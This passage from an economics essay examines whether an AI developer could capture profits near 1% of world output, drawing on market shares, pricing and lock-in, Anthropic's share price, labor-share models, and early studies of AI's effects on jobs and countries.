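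A developer's share of usage can also differ from its share of revenue or profit. Suppose one developer sells 20 units of usage at $10 each and spends $9 on each, while another sells 80 units at $1 and spends 50 cents on each. The first has 20% of usage, 71% of revenue and 33% of profit. Something similar may explain why Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July, while Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in a quarter. Profit matters most for the windfall premise, but no index measures it for the model market.

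### Prices, switching and lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards its marginal cost. At least three developers have models of similar quality, customers can compare them on public tests, and routing tools make switching easy. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, but they are good enough for a growing share of tasks. Narayanan and Kapur also point to railroads, electricity, telecoms and airlines, whose builders created far more value than they kept. Net margins in aviation are typically 2–4%.

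Anthropic's accounts show only mild price pressure so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, around 5% of second-quarter sales. Higher usage more than made up for this. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times total spending on computing, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. That total includes computing used for purposes other than answering customers' requests, so prices were well above marginal cost.

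One explanation is that computing power is scarce. Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass as companies build more data centers and improve their software, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to support high margins. Anthropic's accounts cannot show who is right, because they cover a period of rapid growth and tight supply.

Developers are also trying to make switching harder. A business that uses an AI product for a long time builds up saved conversations, document indexes, custom instructions and automated procedures, and its employees get used to the product. Developers can add multi-year contracts, minimum spending commitments and prepaid credits. Narayanan and Kapur think the potential for lock-in is strongest with AI agents that act as "digital workers" within a company's teams, and give Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first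 major example. Such an agent could learn so much about how the company works that replacing it would be very disruptive. It would also compete for spending on labor, which is far larger than businesses' technology budgets.

Customer lock-in is the most plausible path from today's model business to a much larger and more profitable one, but it faces obstacles. Large customers can insist on the ability to move their data. Much of that data sits in software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can bundle AI with products that businesses already buy. OpenAI's marketplace for customized chatbots created little lock-in. If customers do become locked in, several developers could each keep their own, which would raise margins without giving any of them the whole market.

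### Faster research and unreleased models

A developer could pull away from its rivals if its AI speeds up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as making this the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

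METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it does not show whether the company is gaining on its rivals. If all leading developers have sped up equally, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a year did before, but rivals can still match each product six months later. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

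Market data may not show a developer's growing lead at all. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than those they sell. Such a model adds training costs to its developer's accounts but no sales, even if the developer is using it to build its successor. Usage shares and third-quarter sales therefore reflect competition between released models, and could look much the same whether the leaders' internal models were close in capability or far apart.

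### What Anthropic's share price implies

Share prices offer a rough check, since investors try to value future products as well as current ones. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19. Suppose it has some chance of earning $1.2 trillion a year (roughly today's windfall threshold) in ten years, and investors would then value it at 20 times that profit, or $24 trillion. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that would be worth $9.25 trillion today. If the company were worth nothing otherwise, a price of $1.75 trillion would imply a 19% chance of the windfall.

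That is a ceiling, because the company would surely be worth something without a windfall. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Highest implied chance |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Company value of about $2.2 trillion, as on December 4 | 23% |
| Value of 10 times profit | 38% |
| Value of 30 times profit | 13% |
| Windfall in 5 years | 12% |
| Windfall in 20 years | 49% |
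| Discount rate of 15% | 29% |
| Profit of $2.1 trillion | 11% |
| Worth $1 trillion today if no windfall occurs | 9% |

The $2.1 trillion row allows for a growing world economy. If GWP grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, 1% of it will be about $2.1 trillion in ten years, so a profit of $1.2 trillion will fall well short of a windfall. Issuing new shares would raise the ceiling, from the original 19% to 24% if today's shareholders ended up with only 80% of the company.

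The calculation also assumes that the share price reflects sensible expectations. Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company in its offering, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers may have set the price. The calculation covers only Anthropic, and investors could put a higher chance on some AI company earning a windfall than on Anthropic doing so.

A $1.75 trillion price for Anthropic also does not require any chance of a windfall. PitchBook, an investment-data firm, estimated before the filing that a value of $965 billion would require $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins of 40–50%. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the company's value, $1.75 trillion would require roughly $630–820 billion. Even if 30% of the higher figure were pre-tax profit, Anthropic would earn about $245 billion a year, less than Nvidia earns at its current rate.

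## Wages, employment and who receives the income from AI

A small group could also grow rich from AI even if no firm dominates its market. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that if AI replaces workers, businesses will spend a smaller share of their income on wages and keep more for their owners. A minority of people own most capital, so inequality would probably rise. In the extreme case, AI would outperform people at every task anyone would pay for, and many people would become unemployable. Retraining would help little if workers' new skills were out of date before they finished the course.

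The authors noted that experts disagree about AI's effect on employment. They did not forecast large and lasting unemployment, but thought a realistic chance of it was reason enough to plan.

### How easily AI replaces labor

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily production can replace labor with capital. In the standard model, businesses combine labor L with capital K, which includes machines, buildings and AI. Competition pays each according to what one more unit of it would add to output. The ratio of capital income to labor income is then proportional to:

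(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose workers receive 60% of income, so the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. Capital per worker then quadruples.

| σ | Exponent | New ratio of capital to labor income | New labor share | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.17 | 86% | +104% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 60% | +74% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 43% | +40% |

When σ is low, extra capital is of little use without more workers. A delivery company that buys more vans needs more drivers, who can then ask for higher pay. If σ is high, the company can buy vans that drive themselves, so its investment need not raise drivers' pay.

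Wages rise in all three rows, even where the labor share falls by 17 percentage points. If the elasticity is above 1, wages in this model still grow, but more slowly than output. According to a footnote in the 2020 report, wages rise if the elasticity is below 1 and the wage *share* falls if it is above 1, which could be misread to mean that wages themselves fall in the second case.

Wages can fall if AI acts as additional workers instead of better tools. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models output as A × F(K, L + M), where A is productivity, K is capital, L is human labor, and M is machine labor that can do anything a person can. Suppose human and machine workers together always receive 60% of income, and the economy adds three machine workers for every person but no other capital. Output rises to 2.3 times its old level, wages fall by 43%, and people's share of income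 drops to 15%. If other capital also quadruples, wages return to their original level, but people still receive 15% of a much larger total.

### If AI can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without bound. In the model, some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck. Output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more of this work or its value rises without limit. Other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Because the number of workers is limited, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

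If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything workers do, and A is output per unit of computing power. Total wages are A × H. If H is 10 units and each unit produces $1 trillion a year, wages total $10 trillion however large Q becomes. Their share of all income falls from half when Q is 10 to a tenth when Q is 90 and 1% when Q is 990.

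Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This argument can fail if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy. It also applies only to total wages, so a particular group's pay can still drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only those workers could do.

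Critics dispute the assumption that AI will be able to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that human labor remains necessary if even one essential physical task cannot be automated. Under Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, that task's value would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is people's capacity to check AI's output.

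Restrepo's model assumes competitive markets, so its result doesn't depend on monopoly. The income goes to whoever owns the computing power, which could be a few companies or millions of people. But a labor share near zero would make a windfall much easier to earn. If nearly all the world's income went to computing power, a firm that owned 2% of that computing power and kept half of the income from it after depreciation and other costs would have a profit of about 1% of GWP. Fifty such firms could all earn windfalls at once, in a market with a concentration index of only 200.

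### Who receives the capital share

A fall in workers' share of income from today's levels would be weak evidence about how many firms gain. Capital income includes rents, interest and the profits of every business, large or small. If workers lose ten percentage points of national income, the money could go to millions of landowners, lenders and shopkeepers.

One firm could also earn a windfall while workers do well. Suppose world output rises from 100 to 110 and total wages rise from 55 to 61. Workers' share of output then rises slightly, from 55% to 55.5%. If one firm receives 1.1 of the remaining 49 as profit, it earns 1% of world output.

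Research on "superstar" firms, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention, connects market concentration to the labor share. David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, studied US census data on firms from 1982 onwards. The labor share fell most in industries where sales became most concentrated. It fell mainly because sales moved to firms that already spent relatively little of their income on labor. Suppose most firms in an industry pay workers 70% of the value they add, but a very productive one pays 40%. If the productive firm grows from a fifth of the industry to half, the industry's labor share drops from 64% to 55%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays.

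*The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2021) complicates this account. It examines US factories from 1967 to 2012, when the labor share in manufacturing fell from 61% to 41% but rose by about three percentage points at the typical factory. Kehrig and Vincent attribute the overall fall to factories whose labor share dropped as they grew, not to established superstars pulling further ahead. The labor share at these factories rebounded after five to eight years. If AI companies follow the same pattern, a firm's exceptional profits might not last long even while the economy-wide labor share stays low.

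### Record profits in the United States

US employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half. A separate official measure of workers' share covers only nonfarm businesses, so its level is not comparable. It fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It fell again in the second quarter, to 52.8%.

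Corporate profits, by contrast, reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. With GDP at about $33 trillion, that is roughly $4.9 trillion a year. Profits rose by another $206 billion, at an annual rate, in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A windfall of $1.28 trillion would equal about a quarter of current US corporate profits.

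Profit growth is much more concentrated than total profits. *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that ten companies would supply over two-thirds of third-quarter earnings growth in the S&P 500, with Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron alone supplying more than a third. Company earnings can also include gains unrelated to sales. Amazon, for example, added more than $50 billion to its second-quarter profit because its stake in Anthropic rose in value. Such gains do not explain the record profit share, because the national accounts exclude them.

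AI probably did not cause most of the fall in the labor share. In the nonfarm series, the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the decline came before modern chatbots. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind today's margins also largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring. Economists disagree about what caused the longer decline. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income as possible causes. If a business owner takes $100,000 as profit instead of salary, the measured labor share can fall even though nobody is richer or poorer.

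AI may still have raised the profit share recently through chip sales. Buyers treat chips as an investment and spread the cost over several years, while the seller books its profit at once. Nvidia's latest annualized profit equals about 0.9% of US GDP, which is large enough that it can noticeably raise the capital share even before AI replaces any workers.

### Early effects on jobs

Studies of employment differ on whether AI has begun to displace workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

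The 19% is a relative figure. If employment of young workers had grown from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs, a 19% gap would mean it had fallen from 100 to about 89 in exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. The study linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours, then compared changes over time between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. An earlier version covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Most employers encouraged chatbot use and workers reported benefits, but the results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. According to the University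 of Chicago's summary, this held even for early-career jobs and intensive users.

The two results may both be right. The Danish estimates stop about 18 months before the American data do, and AI became far more capable in between. The American researchers compared occupations, so the gap they found could partly reflect some other shock to the same jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. If AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners throughout an occupation, it could affect both adopters and non-adopters, and the Danish comparison between them would miss much of the change.

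AI's effects on freelance work can be uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites another study in which demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

Even large job losses would not by themselves produce a windfall. Suppose a company replaces a $60,000-a-year job with AI that costs $6,000 a year, and the developer keeps 15% of that, or $900, as profit. The developer would have to replace 1.4 billion such jobs to earn $1.28 trillion a year. If it could charge $50,000 and keep $40,000, 32 million jobs would be enough. The price a developer can charge, which depends on competition, therefore matters more to whether it earns a windfall than the number of workers its AI replaces.

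### Which countries gain and lose

The people who lose work to AI may live in a different country from those who receive the profits. Many companies in rich countries rely on call centers abroad, for example. Suppose an American bank closes a foreign call center with a $1 billion annual payroll and instead pays an American developer $200 million a year for AI. The foreign country loses $1 billion a year in wages. The bank saves $800 million, though competition may force it to pass some of that on to customers, and the developer makes $30 million at a 15% margin. The country that lost the jobs has no obvious claim to tax either company's gain.

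O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. At the 21% federal rate, an annual profit of $1.28 trillion taxed entirely in the United States would bring its government about $270 billion. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, but a national government would most likely share the proceeds only with its own residents. Some of the profit would go abroad because foreigners can own shares in American companies, but it would go mostly to countries that already have savings to invest.

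O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that AI could close the usual route out of poverty, in which a country industrializes by offering cheap labor. If machines do the work for less, low wages stop attracting factories. Poorer countries could suffer even if automation reached rich countries first, because workers in rich countries who lost their incomes would buy fewer of poorer countries' exports.
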